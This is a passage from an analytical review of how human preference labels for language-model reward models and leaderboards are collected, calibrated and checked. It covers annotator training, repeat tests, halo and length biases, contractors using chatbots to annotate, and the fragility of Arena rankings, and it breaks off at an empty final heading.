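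Raczynski's own experiment used the task most similar to judging long model responses. He randomly assigned 66 experienced essay scorers to train either alone at their own pace or in a group with a trainer. All 66 then scored the same 50 essays, and those who trained alone matched the experts' scores about as well as those who trained in a group. A project might therefore save money by letting annotators train alone. But everyone received training, so the experiment can't show how much training helped. Essay scorers also work toward an official standard, which many helpfulness projects lack.

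### What calibration can remove

An entry test or a training session can remove real differences of opinion along with mistakes. Suppose that 60% of potential annotators usually prefer concise answers and 40% detailed ones. The people who wrote a 20-pair entry test prefer concise answers, so they marked the shorter answer as correct in the six pairs that differ mainly in length. On the other 14 pairs, all annotators match the official answer 90% of the time. On those six, annotators who prefer concise answers still match it 90% of the time, but those who prefer detailed ones match it 10% of the time.

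With a pass mark of 16, about 96% of the first group and 3% of the second will pass. This is what happens to judgments of pairs that come down to length:

| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who like concise answers | 60% | 98% |
| Choices of the concise answer | 58% | 88% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 51% | 79% |

Agreement rises sharply, but the labels now show an overwhelming preference for concise answers that the original group didn't have. A developer could easily mistake the higher agreement for better labels. A reward model trained on these labels would learn the test writers' taste. Annotator training can have the same effect if a trainer tells people who like detail that their scores are wrong. Removing annotators who often disagree with the rest also disproportionately excludes people with minority tastes.

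Defenders of calibration can reply that much of the disagreement between untrained annotators doesn't reflect differences in taste. People skip instructions, miss factual errors and interpret a rating of 4 differently. Leaving these differences in place adds noise that makes minority views harder to detect. A developer may also want labels that follow a specific definition of helpfulness, just as an exam board wants essays marked to its own standard.

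Researchers who screen and filter can still allow for differences in taste. Wang and colleagues accepted differences of up to two points, partly because annotators can reasonably disagree, and Ma and colleagues didn't impose a fixed standard once people had passed the test.

The defenders are right about mistakes and about the meaning of the scale. A project can test people on pairs where one response has a checkable error, such as a wrong date or an ignored instruction, and teach them what each score means. It has much less reason to screen people for their preferences on length or tone, unless it has openly decided what length or tone it wants. In the example above, both groups would pass at the same rate if the test left out the six pairs about length.

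### An experiment that would isolate calibration

To measure the effect of calibration, researchers need to change the training and nothing else. They could randomly divide 120 annotators into three equal groups:

| Group | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Guidelines only | Read the guidelines |
| Practice | Read the guidelines and rate 40 practice responses |
| Calibration | Do the same practice, receive feedback and discuss the scores in teams of five |

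The study would include a practice group because practice alone can improve ratings. All three groups would then rate the same 300 new responses without discussing them. Six annotators from each group would rate each response, so each person would rate 45. The researchers would analyse everyone's first answers without removing any. With an ICC of around 0.3, the margin of error for each group would be about 0.05, or a little more if annotators within a group vary a lot.

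Some responses should contain errors that the researchers can verify. For the rest, the users who wrote the prompts should rate beforehand how helpful they found the responses. If calibration helps annotators catch more errors and predict the users' ratings better, it has improved the labels. If annotators agree more with each other but match the users' ratings less, they have probably learned the trainers' preferences.

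The researchers should also compare agreement within and between teams. For each response, they could collect ratings from three calibrated annotators from each of two teams. If teammates agree much more with each other than with the other team, the discussions have produced separate habits in each team instead of a common standard. Researchers can't make this comparison if they train all the annotators together.

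Half of the annotators in each group could make forced choices instead of giving ratings, with enough annotators added to keep the estimates precise. Calibration teaches annotators what a 3 means, which should help with ratings but not with choices, so it may narrow any gap in agreement between the two formats. If it does, studies that compare formats using untrained annotators will overstate the advantage of side-by-side choices for projects that train their annotators well.

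## Whether disagreement is error and whether agreement shows validity

Annotators may disagree because their own judgments are inconsistent, because they interpret "helpful" differently, or because they have different preferences. Only some of this disagreement is error. High agreement doesn't necessarily show that the labels are valid either, since annotators can agree because they share a bias or copied their answers from the same chatbot.

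### Three causes of the same split

Suppose that annotators compare two surfing itineraries and 60% of their answers favour plan A. The split could arise in any of these ways:

| Why the answers split 60 to 40 | Two annotators agree | One annotator agrees with their own earlier answer | Two annotators agree once they share a definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds the plans nearly equal and picks A 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 52% |
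| 60% take "helpful" to mean full of information, 40% take it to mean easy to follow | 52% | 100% | Up to 100% |
| 60% want more surfing, 40% want a cheaper trip | 52% | 100% | 52% |

Ordinary agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% in every row, so it can't be used to tell the causes apart. Researchers can separate wavering from the other two by asking the same people again. To separate different readings from different wants, they have to clarify the question without dictating the answer. A guideline to prefer the cheaper plan would raise agreement in the last row too, but only by overruling the people who want to surf.

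The repeat test also shows how much of the disagreement comes from wavering. If one annotator picks A with probability p and another with probability q, and nobody remembers their earlier answers, then

average repeat agreement − agreement between the two = (p − q)²

Suppose annotators repeat their own choices 80% of the time and match each other 65% of the time. Of the 35 percentage points of disagreement, 20 would remain even if everyone had the same leanings, and the other 15 come from differences between people.

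A similar calculation works for scores. In the translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, with one translation on screen, two annotators' scores differed by 20.0 points on average, and one annotator's repeated scores differed by 9.7. If these two kinds of difference have similarly shaped distributions, annotators' inconsistency with themselves accounts for about (9.7 ÷ 20.0)², or 24%, of the squared disagreement. This estimate is rough, because the same calculation gives 55%, 38% and 20% for two, three and four translations on screen.

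Repeating a question can't reveal that annotators read it differently, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repeat test. Researchers can ask annotators for their reasons instead. In *natural language inference*, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually gave the same label. But *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that matching labels hid different readings in about 13% of its data. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline the annotator applied to each item, which would expose many of these differences without a written explanation.

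### The same comparisons three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a repeat test on answers from recent models. Its participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

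| First answer | Same side on the repeat | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

These intervals treat the comparisons as independent, but only ten people made them, so the real uncertainty is greater. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance, although it fits Peng and colleagues' finding that strong choices also match other people's choices more often.

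The 68% is further above chance than it looks, because participants could answer "about the same" on the repeat, and this counted as a failure to choose the same side. In the main study, 18% of answers were ties, so people answering at random with the same share of ties would pick their earlier side only 41% of the time. The published figures don't separate people who reversed their preference from people who moved to a tie, which is a much smaller change.

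Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so no two people judged the same pairs. The study therefore has no agreement rate between annotators to compare with the 68%, and it can't show how much people would disagree with each other beyond their own inconsistency.

Because slight preferences had low consistency, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong ones. It predicted 72.8% of these, which they describe as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. That rate isn't necessarily a ceiling on the model's accuracy. If people choose one side of every pair 85% of the time, they will repeat their choice on about 75% of pairs, but a model that always predicts the likelier side will be right 85% of the time. If they are certain about half of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, they will also repeat their choice on 75% of pairs, but no model can be right more than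 75% of the time. Labeling each pair several times would distinguish these cases.

### Different scores for similar items

Most preference datasets contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, the conversation dataset that Broukhim and colleagues also used. They suspected that many labels are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political questions varied almost at random from one survey to the next.

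The researchers used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were. They looked for pairs of similar prompts where the same annotator's scores for the responses differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and found 136 among 683 pairs, or 20%. But an appendix reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs among 43,933, or 55%, at the same similarity threshold.

The obvious objection is that similar prompts aren't identical. In fact, nearly all of the 136 pairs do have identical prompts, but more than half have different responses:

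| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Similar prompts, scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Practically identical responses as well | 65 |
| Same model as well | 44 |

Someone who gives different scores to two different answers isn't being inconsistent. The search matches prompts, so the responses can differ however similar the prompts have to be. This also weakens the paper's robustness check, which shows that the rate stays at 54% to 55% at every similarity threshold.

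The remaining 44 cases are more convincing. One annotator scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, each time in reply to "Hello". But the earlier conversation may have differed, and a polite reply to "thank you", for example, may deserve a lower score after bad advice than after good advice. More importantly, the paper doesn't report how many identical items received similar scores both times, so the 44 cases don't show how often annotators were inconsistent.

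Ghafouri and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences in an annotator's scores. This threshold doesn't separate real instability from ordinary noise. If the differences are normally distributed around zero, about 32% will exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however small the standard deviation is.

The widely quotable result in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. It comes from PluriHarms, a different dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

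inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected for random groups of that person's ratings

This consistency measure compares an annotator's ratings of different requests within a theme, not repeated ratings of the same request. Those requests can differ widely in harmfulness, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes a harmless privacy question from a dangerous one will look less consistent than one who rates both 70. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so filtering them out leaves a stricter panel. That would change some classifications even if everyone's ratings were perfectly stable.

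The published figure of 18.6% is doubtful. In simulations with panels of five, 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts changed classification when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would therefore change about 11% of classifications. The published figure looks like the two counts added together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

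A more direct test in the same paper compared ratings of requests that differ mainly in wording. Across three such pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls "ignoring alarms" and 0 to a request for a plan that involved suppressing its automatic shutdown. But all annotators together rated the first request 15 points higher on average, so many may have seen a real difference between the two.

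Planned repeats would avoid all these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random but not to rank careful annotators. At 80% consistency, the margin of error with 20 repeats is about 18 percentage points.

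### Asking for an opinion or prescribing a standard

What disagreement means depends on what annotators were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators are asked for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they are all asked to apply one view written down in guidelines.

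They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines led to a very large improvement, while a short definition had no measurable benefit. More lopsided answers don't explain the improvement, because the rarer answer made up between 17% and 21% of the labels in every group, as calculated from the published figures.

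In a prescriptive project, low agreement means that annotators are misapplying the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the project should fix whichever is at fault. In a descriptive project, low agreement may just mean that people hold different views. Röttger and colleagues argue that agreement then measures at most how subjective the task is, not the quality of the annotators or the data. Some of the disagreement may still come from carelessness, so a descriptive project needs repeats even more than a prescriptive one.

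High agreement under detailed guidelines shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules capture what users find hateful or helpful.

Chatbot Arena is clearly descriptive, because visitors vote for whichever answer they like, but many helpfulness projects fall between the two approaches. HelpSteer2, for example, has detailed guidelines, which its researchers clarified during collection, but annotators still had to weigh the different qualities. When annotators disagree, the label alone doesn't show whether someone broke a rule or used judgment the rules allowed. Röttger and colleagues warn that data collected this way neither captures people's range of views nor consistently reflects one of them.

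### Modelling disagreement instead of removing it

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because two different labels may both be right. Developers can keep that variation when they train a reward model. If 60% of annotators prefer A, they can replace the single winner in the training penalty with both shares:

penalty = −0.6·log σ(d) − 0.4·log(1 − σ(d))

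Here d is the score of A minus the score of B. The penalty is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which puts A ahead by only 0.41 points. If the developer records A as the winner and discards the votes, the penalty keeps falling as d grows, so the reward model learns to treat a close vote like a unanimous one.

An average score still can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the users love and half hate. Distributional preference learning, which Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by predicting a range of possible scores for each answer. Other methods model the people who give the ratings. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how a panel with a chosen mix of backgrounds would judge an item. The developer then has to choose that mix openly, instead of letting it depend on who signed up for the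 annotation work.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the reward model information about the individual user. On participants not seen in training, the model's accuracy was 67.0% using only features of the responses, such as length and quality, and 72.8% when features for how well each response used the person's memories were added. The weights on these features are the same for everyone, though, so the model can learn that people dislike unjustified assumptions about their lives, but not that one user minds them much more than another does.

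Ghafouri and colleagues object that personalised models assume people have stable preferences. If someone answers at random, a model of that person will learn random answers. This is a good reason to collect repeated labels before personalising, but not to discard everyone who changes their mind. A person who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference that a model can use.

### Errors that an overall score can miss

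A stable result can still be invalid. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, split its human labels into random halves and compared the overall preferences from each. The reliability was 0.966 when the ads had no label and 0.975 when they did. Averages can be very stable even if individual annotators waver, but a bias that all annotators share will appear in both halves.

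Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested what overall scores capture. One group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether the same answers contained each of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the request lowered it much less.

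People may care little about facts, but the measured effect of factual errors on overall scores could also be weak because the crowdworkers who marked errors often missed factual ones. A noisy measure of errors will appear to have a weaker effect than a precise one. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who uses overall scores to check accuracy.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either confidently or cautiously. The researchers marked errors in 300 answers and compared their marks with those of crowdworkers. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in confident answers and fewer in cautious ones. Overall quality scores also correlated at 0.68 with how assertive other people found the answers. The missed errors are evidence of bias, but the correlation alone isn't, because better answers may deserve more confidence.

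The experiment used models from 2023, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make confident wording more justified or more misleading. Tripathi and colleagues' 2025 tests included assertive rewrites, but the judges were language models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides newer evidence from people, but it covers headings and length, not assertiveness.

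### Length and headings

In that study, the number of headings and the length of the answer were the two strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. They came ahead of every feature related to memory:

| Feature of the answer or question | Change in the odds of preferring the answer with memories, per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| More headings than the other answer | × 1.9 |
| Longer than the other answer | × 1.8 |
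| Memories more relevant to the question | × 1.5 |

These are associations among 291 pairs with strong preferences. Longer answers may contain more useful information, and headings may help readers find it, so preferring them isn't necessarily a bias. To test for bias, researchers could pad an answer without adding information and see whether people like it more.

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.08 with the number of characters in a response and 0.06 with its verbosity rating, down from 0.20 and 0.26 in the first HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that long answers now influence annotators less. The guidelines may have helped, because in their example about a pop song, a response loses a point for unnecessary words.

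The two results don't necessarily conflict. The memory study compared answers to the same question, while the HelpSteer2 correlations cover answers to many different questions. Questions vary in how long an answer they need, which can hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question. A fairer comparison would correlate the difference in length between the two answers in each HelpSteer2 pair with their difference in helpfulness.

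### Correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2

The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 could reflect a real relationship between the two qualities, as its researchers suggest, or it could come from a halo effect, in which an overall impression of an answer influences the ratings of its separate qualities. An annotator who dislikes an answer may rate it as less correct without finding a mistake.

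Hosking and colleagues found signs of a halo effect when they showed annotators answers paired with the wrong questions. The mismatch made the answers irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and annotators had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors and internal contradictions in the mismatched answers.

A third explanation is that the HelpSteer2 guidelines' definitions of correctness and helpfulness overlap. A fully correct answer must include all necessary details and complete the whole task, and a fully helpful answer must do what the prompt asked. An answer that covers only three days of a five-day itinerary should therefore lose points on both.

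The reliability of the scores suggests that something besides a real link raised the correlation. Even when two independent sets of ratings measure the same quality, their reliability limits how strongly they can be expected to correlate. For both helpfulness and correctness, kappa between two annotators was 0.79 after filtering. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three annotators would have a reliability of about 0.92. If separate groups had rated correctness and helpfulness, the correlation would be about 0.92 at most, and probably lower, because the filtering inflated kappa.

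The observed 0.94 is higher because the same annotators gave both scores, so the errors in the two scores were correlated. The cause could be a halo effect, but it could also be a factual mistake, since an annotator who wrongly believes that a date is false has good reason to lower both scores. Having separate groups rate the two qualities would remove these shared errors, although the definitions would still overlap.

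If there is a halo effect, a model trained on the correctness scores to be accurate might learn to write answers that people like and score highly for correctness, without making fewer mistakes.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Some annotators don't form an impression of the answer at all. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, 22 September) that contractors who were supposed to give OpenAI human feedback had lost their jobs for using AI to do it. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that it bans language models for this work and immediately removes anyone it catches using them. Cox gives no figures for how common the practice is.

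When annotators use chatbots, agreement can rise because language models are much more consistent than people. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), one model labelled the same 1,000 texts twice with an alpha of 0.99. The alpha between two different models was 0.80, and agreement between models and crowdworkers was notably lower.

Suppose that two annotators agree 65% of the time unless both use a chatbot, in which case they agree 95% of the time:

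| Annotators who use a chatbot | Overall agreement | Chatbot users' agreement with everyone else | Other annotators' agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | – | 65% |
| 10% | 65% | 68% | 65% |
| 30% | 68% | 74% | 65% |
| 50% | 73% | 80% | 65% |

If some annotators cheat by using a chatbot to produce their labels, a project is unlikely to notice, because overall agreement barely rises unless many people do it. But annotators who do this agree with their colleagues more than honest annotators do, so a project that removes the people who agree least will tend to remove honest annotators first, and the share of chatbot labels will grow.

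A model's labels may also agree with a person's about as well as another person's would. Davide and Collovà initially used a language model as one of their two annotators. On the yes-or-no question of whether an answer was corrected, its kappa with the human annotator was 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the person who replaced it, though the sample was too small for that difference to mean much. On the five-label version, the model agreed less well with the human annotator and never used two of the labels, which would have been a better clue that its labels didn't come from a person.

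Repeat tests don't solve the problem, because someone who asks the same chatbot twice will usually get the same answer. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, suggests treating unusually stable labels as a warning sign. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role, then did it again months later. The segments began and ended in much the same places, but many of the labels changed. Language models were more consistent in where each role began.

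The human evidence comes from a single reader of unusual text, so it isn't enough to set a threshold for preference labels. A careful annotator with firm opinions could also produce labels that look suspiciously stable.

Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Repeating pairs would expose the random choices. It would not catch someone who reliably picks the worst response, but including pairs where one answer contains an obvious error would.

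## What labels do to benchmark results and whether the results repeat

Most people who rely on preference labels see only the result of an evaluation, such as a win rate or leaderboard rank. Noisy labels do little harm if repeating the evaluation with new annotators gives the same result.

### Repeating published evaluations

Researchers have seldom tried to repeat human evaluations, and often they couldn't have done so. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) reviewed five years of human evaluations in natural language processing and estimated that only about 5% were repeatable. To repeat an evaluation, a second lab needs the exact question, the answer options, the outputs that annotators saw and a description of the annotators, but papers often omit some of this. Journals and conferences have introduced reporting checklists, but *Illusions of the Gold Standard* notes that authors fill these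 in themselves and reviewers rarely audit them.

According to the *ReproHum* project page from CiTIUS, a Spanish research centre, 20 labs are working together on more than 50 attempts to repeat evaluations from the previous ten years.

The same rating format can produce different results when a study is repeated. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser repeated a study in which people compared the fluency of texts written by language models. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants or their individual answers. They couldn't reproduce the results, and their participants were more inclined to choose one text over the other than the original participants were.

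A change in how often people declare a tie can move the scores a long way without changing which system wins. Here is an invented example:

| | A is better | Equal | B is better | A's share of the decided votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 30% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Repeat | 54% | 10% | 36% | 60% |

A's win rate nearly doubles, but the ratio of A's wins to B's stays the same. Whether the repeat succeeded depends on whether we compare win rates or rankings. *QRA++* (2025) therefore measures reproducibility separately for individual scores, system rankings and conclusions, instead of classing the whole repeat as a success or failure.

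A common measure of how well individual scores repeat is the coefficient of variation, the spread of the repeated scores divided by their average. With two runs and a correction for the small sample, it is close to the gap between the scores as a percentage of their average. If a system scores 4.0 in one study and 3.6 in the next on a scale from 1 to 5, the gap is 10.5%. If the researchers number the same five levels from 0 to 4, the scores become 3.0 and 2.6, and the same 0.4-point gap becomes 14.3%. Comparing formats on this measure therefore requires every scale to start at zero.

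Statistical significance is a poor test of whether a result repeats. Suppose a study finds a difference between two systems that just reaches the 5% significance threshold, and the true difference equals the measured one. An identical repeat will find the same system better 97.5% of the time, but the difference will be significant only half the time. A reversed ranking is therefore much stronger evidence against the original result than a loss of significance.

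A repeat study also has to use the original format. When Bansal and colleagues switched from side-by-side choices to separate ratings, a large advantage for one reward model disappeared, so a lab that changed the format could fail to reproduce a result that would have repeated in the original format.

### More items or more annotators per item

A team with money for 1,000 labels can have one person judge each of 1,000 prompts, or ten people judge each of 100. Suppose it wants to know how much better people rate model A's answers than model B's. An annotator scores both answers to a prompt, and the difference between the two scores is one label. With N prompts, K annotators per prompt and a different person behind every label,

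variance of the average difference = item variance ÷ N + residual variance ÷ (N × K)

The item variance is there because A beats B by more on some prompts than on others. The residual variance comes from annotators who give different labels to the same prompt. Let the item variance be 0.25 and the residual variance 1, in squared points on a five-point scale:

| Prompts | Annotators per prompt | Item part | Residual part | Margin of error, in points |
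|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00025 | 0.001 | ±0.07 |
| 333 | 3 | 0.00075 | 0.001 | ±0.08 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | ±0.12 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0125 | 0.001 | ±0.23 |

The residual part depends only on the total number of labels, so it's the same in every row. The item part shrinks with every new prompt. If new prompts cost nothing, one annotator per prompt is therefore always the best use of a fixed number of labels for estimating the average difference between two models.

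In practice, the same people judge many prompts, and the formula leaves out what follows from that. An annotator's strictness cancels out here, because it lowers both models' scores. A lasting taste for one model's style doesn't. If one person likes A's chatty tone, that preference will turn up in all of their labels, and more prompts won't average it away. When J annotators share the work equally, the variance becomes

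item variance ÷ N + other residual variance ÷ (N × K) + variance of annotators' leanings ÷ J

Suppose that 0.09 of the residual variance comes from such leanings, which means that annotators typically favour one model or the other by about 0.3 points. The margins of error are then:

| Different annotators in total | 1,000 prompts, one label each | 100 prompts, ten labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.07 | ±0.12 |
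| 100 | ±0.09 | ±0.13 |
| 10 | ±0.20 | ±0.22 |

With only ten annotators, using ten times as many prompts barely improves the estimate. Adding annotators helps far more, even if each one labels fewer prompts. A team that uses the simple formula would report a margin of error of 0.07 when the real one is 0.20, and a second team with ten other annotators could easily find a different winner.

### Why the best split depends on the metric

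In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion from the first table. They simulated comparisons between two models on real datasets and looked for the mix of items and annotators that reliably showed a difference with the fewest labels. Every dataset needed at most 1,000 labels on at least one metric, and this mix almost always had more than ten annotators per item.

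The difference comes from what the metric compares. Some metrics ask whether a model predicts how people's answers divide, and not just which answer is most popular. Suppose that 60% of people find a comment toxic. One model correctly predicts 60% and another wrongly predicts 90%. We score each by the average gap between its prediction and the share of annotators who said "toxic":

| Annotators per item | Error of the model that predicts 60% | Error of the model that predicts 90% |
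|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.30 |

With a single annotator, the observed share is always 0% or 100%, so the overconfident model gets the better score. Collecting more items with one label each would make us more certain of this wrong result without correcting it.

Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this research in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They recommend more items for a metric that checks a model against the majority vote, and more annotators for one that measures the range of opinion. They warn that the usual one to five annotators per item is often too few.

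The advice about majority votes doesn't always hold. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with three datasets of safety, toxicity and offensiveness labels. On the toxicity data, one annotator per item was best for accuracy, which here means agreement with the most common label. On the other two datasets, the smallest budget that worked had 40 to 100 annotators per item, possibly because the majority is hard to determine when opinion is closely divided.

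The 2026 study mainly aimed to account for the same person giving more than one label. The researchers created an artificial second model by randomly altering 30% of the human answers, then counted how many labels a test needed to detect that this model was worse. One version of the simulation drew annotators separately for each toxicity item. Another kept the original batches, in which the same people had labelled 20 comments each.

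| Metric, toxicity data | Labels needed, annotators drawn separately | Labels needed, batches kept |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 500 | 2,500 |
| Average error in the predicted shares | 500 | 1,000 |

The researchers describe the first increase as fivefold, but they tried only a few budgets. Accuracy passed the test at 500 labels but not at 250, and with batches it passed at 2,500 but not at 1,000. The real increase could be anywhere between twofold and tenfold.

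In the safety data, the same 123 people had judged all 350 chatbot conversations, so the researchers could follow each person across items. When they altered only 20% of the answers, accuracy required 25,000 labels if they drew annotators separately for each item. If they kept the same annotators throughout, even 50,000 labels weren't enough.

These simulations show that ignoring repeat annotators makes an evaluation look more conclusive than it is. The specific budgets may not apply to helpfulness, because real models don't differ by random errors, and two good answers to the same prompt may be harder to separate than a clean label and a corrupted one. The researchers also had to resample the same few people when an item had fewer annotators than the simulation required. More datasets with a permanent code for each annotator would help, but many public benchmarks leave these codes out.

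### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects votes from a very large number of people, who each judge responses to their own prompts. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once and ranks the language models by their scores.

The basic model has no place for ties. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* *Rankings*, describe how Arena handles them: each win counts as two wins, and each tie counts as one win and one loss. Suppose that 100 people compare models A and B, and that A wins 40 votes, B wins 20 and 40 are ties:

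| Treatment of ties | Wins for A | Wins for B | A's win rate | Gap between the Bradley-Terry scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A win and a loss | 120 | 80 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Dropped | 40 | 20 | 67% | 0.69 |

Counting ties brings the two models' scores closer together. It gives the same result as a forced choice in which every rater who sees a tie flips a coin. If those raters would pick the longer answer instead, removing the tie button would change the ranking.

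Arena can also adjust scores for the style of an answer, which it calls style control. It does this by adding features to the Bradley-Terry model, which is easy to extend in this way, according to Arena's *FAQ*. If voters favour long answers, the adjusted scores estimate how models would compare at equal length. The adjustment can go too far when an answer is longer because it contains more useful information.

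A public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. With evenly matched opponents and no ties, 1,000 votes give a margin of error of about three percentage points on the win rate. Distinguishing two models whose true win rates differ by one percentage point takes many thousands of votes.

### What a few votes can change

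Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between the top two models, deleted the most influential ones and fitted the scores again:

| Votes | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
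| Vision Arena, people | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, people | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, model judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, people | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena votes date from the GPT-4 era. Both of the decisive ones were losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, one to a model in 43rd place and one to a model in 45th. Without them, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview. (The paper describes it as "originally ranked first" at one point, but removing its losses could only have moved it up from second.)

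Upsets like these matter most because a vote moves a score roughly in proportion to how unexpected it is. A loss counts almost twice as much if the model was expected to beat its opponent 95% of the time rather than half the time, because the result differs from the prediction by 0.95 instead of 0.5. A language model that reviewed the two upsets found them atypical, but the votes may still be correct, since a weak model sometimes gives the better answer.

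Huang and colleagues chose the worst possible votes to remove after seeing the data. Losing two votes at random would almost never have changed the leader. Their result shows that the top two models were practically tied, which is alarming only to readers who assume the top-ranked model is really better than the second.

The percentages are also hard to compare between leaderboards. If two models have n votes directly between them, a lead that only just passes the 5% test is about 1.96 × √n votes, so removing a share of 1.96 ÷ √n of the votes will reverse it. That share is 3.4% for 3,355 votes and 0.8% for 57,477. A lead can therefore be equally convincing on two leaderboards and look four times as fragile on the larger one. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert annotators and carefully designed questions made MT-Bench more robust. Those may have helped, but the MT-Bench votes cover only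 six models, which probably differed more from each other than the leaders on Chatbot Arena did.

Careless votes can also distort rankings. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of Arena votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. If random votes affect all models equally, they shrink every gap but don't change the order on average. They distort the ranking more when some models receive more of them than others.

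In November 2025, according to the LMArena blog, Arena began to give each model a unique raw rank and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. An example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking software, lists seven neighbouring models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 ranks first among them, with a score of 1,079 and an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. Five of the other six intervals overlap with o3's, so its rank spread among these seven would run from 1 to 6.

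Intervals don't remove the problem completely, because any cut-off will have borderline cases. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where the intervals showed one clear leader, but deleting a small amount of data was enough to end that lead.

Outsiders can check some of Arena's results. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the ranking code is open and that the site releases a fraction of its data. But a later leaderboard doesn't exactly repeat an earlier one. In October 2026, for instance, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded that image comparisons made in its agent mode would count towards the image leaderboard. A model's rank can then change because different people are asking for different things.

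### Whether human agreement limits a model's accuracy

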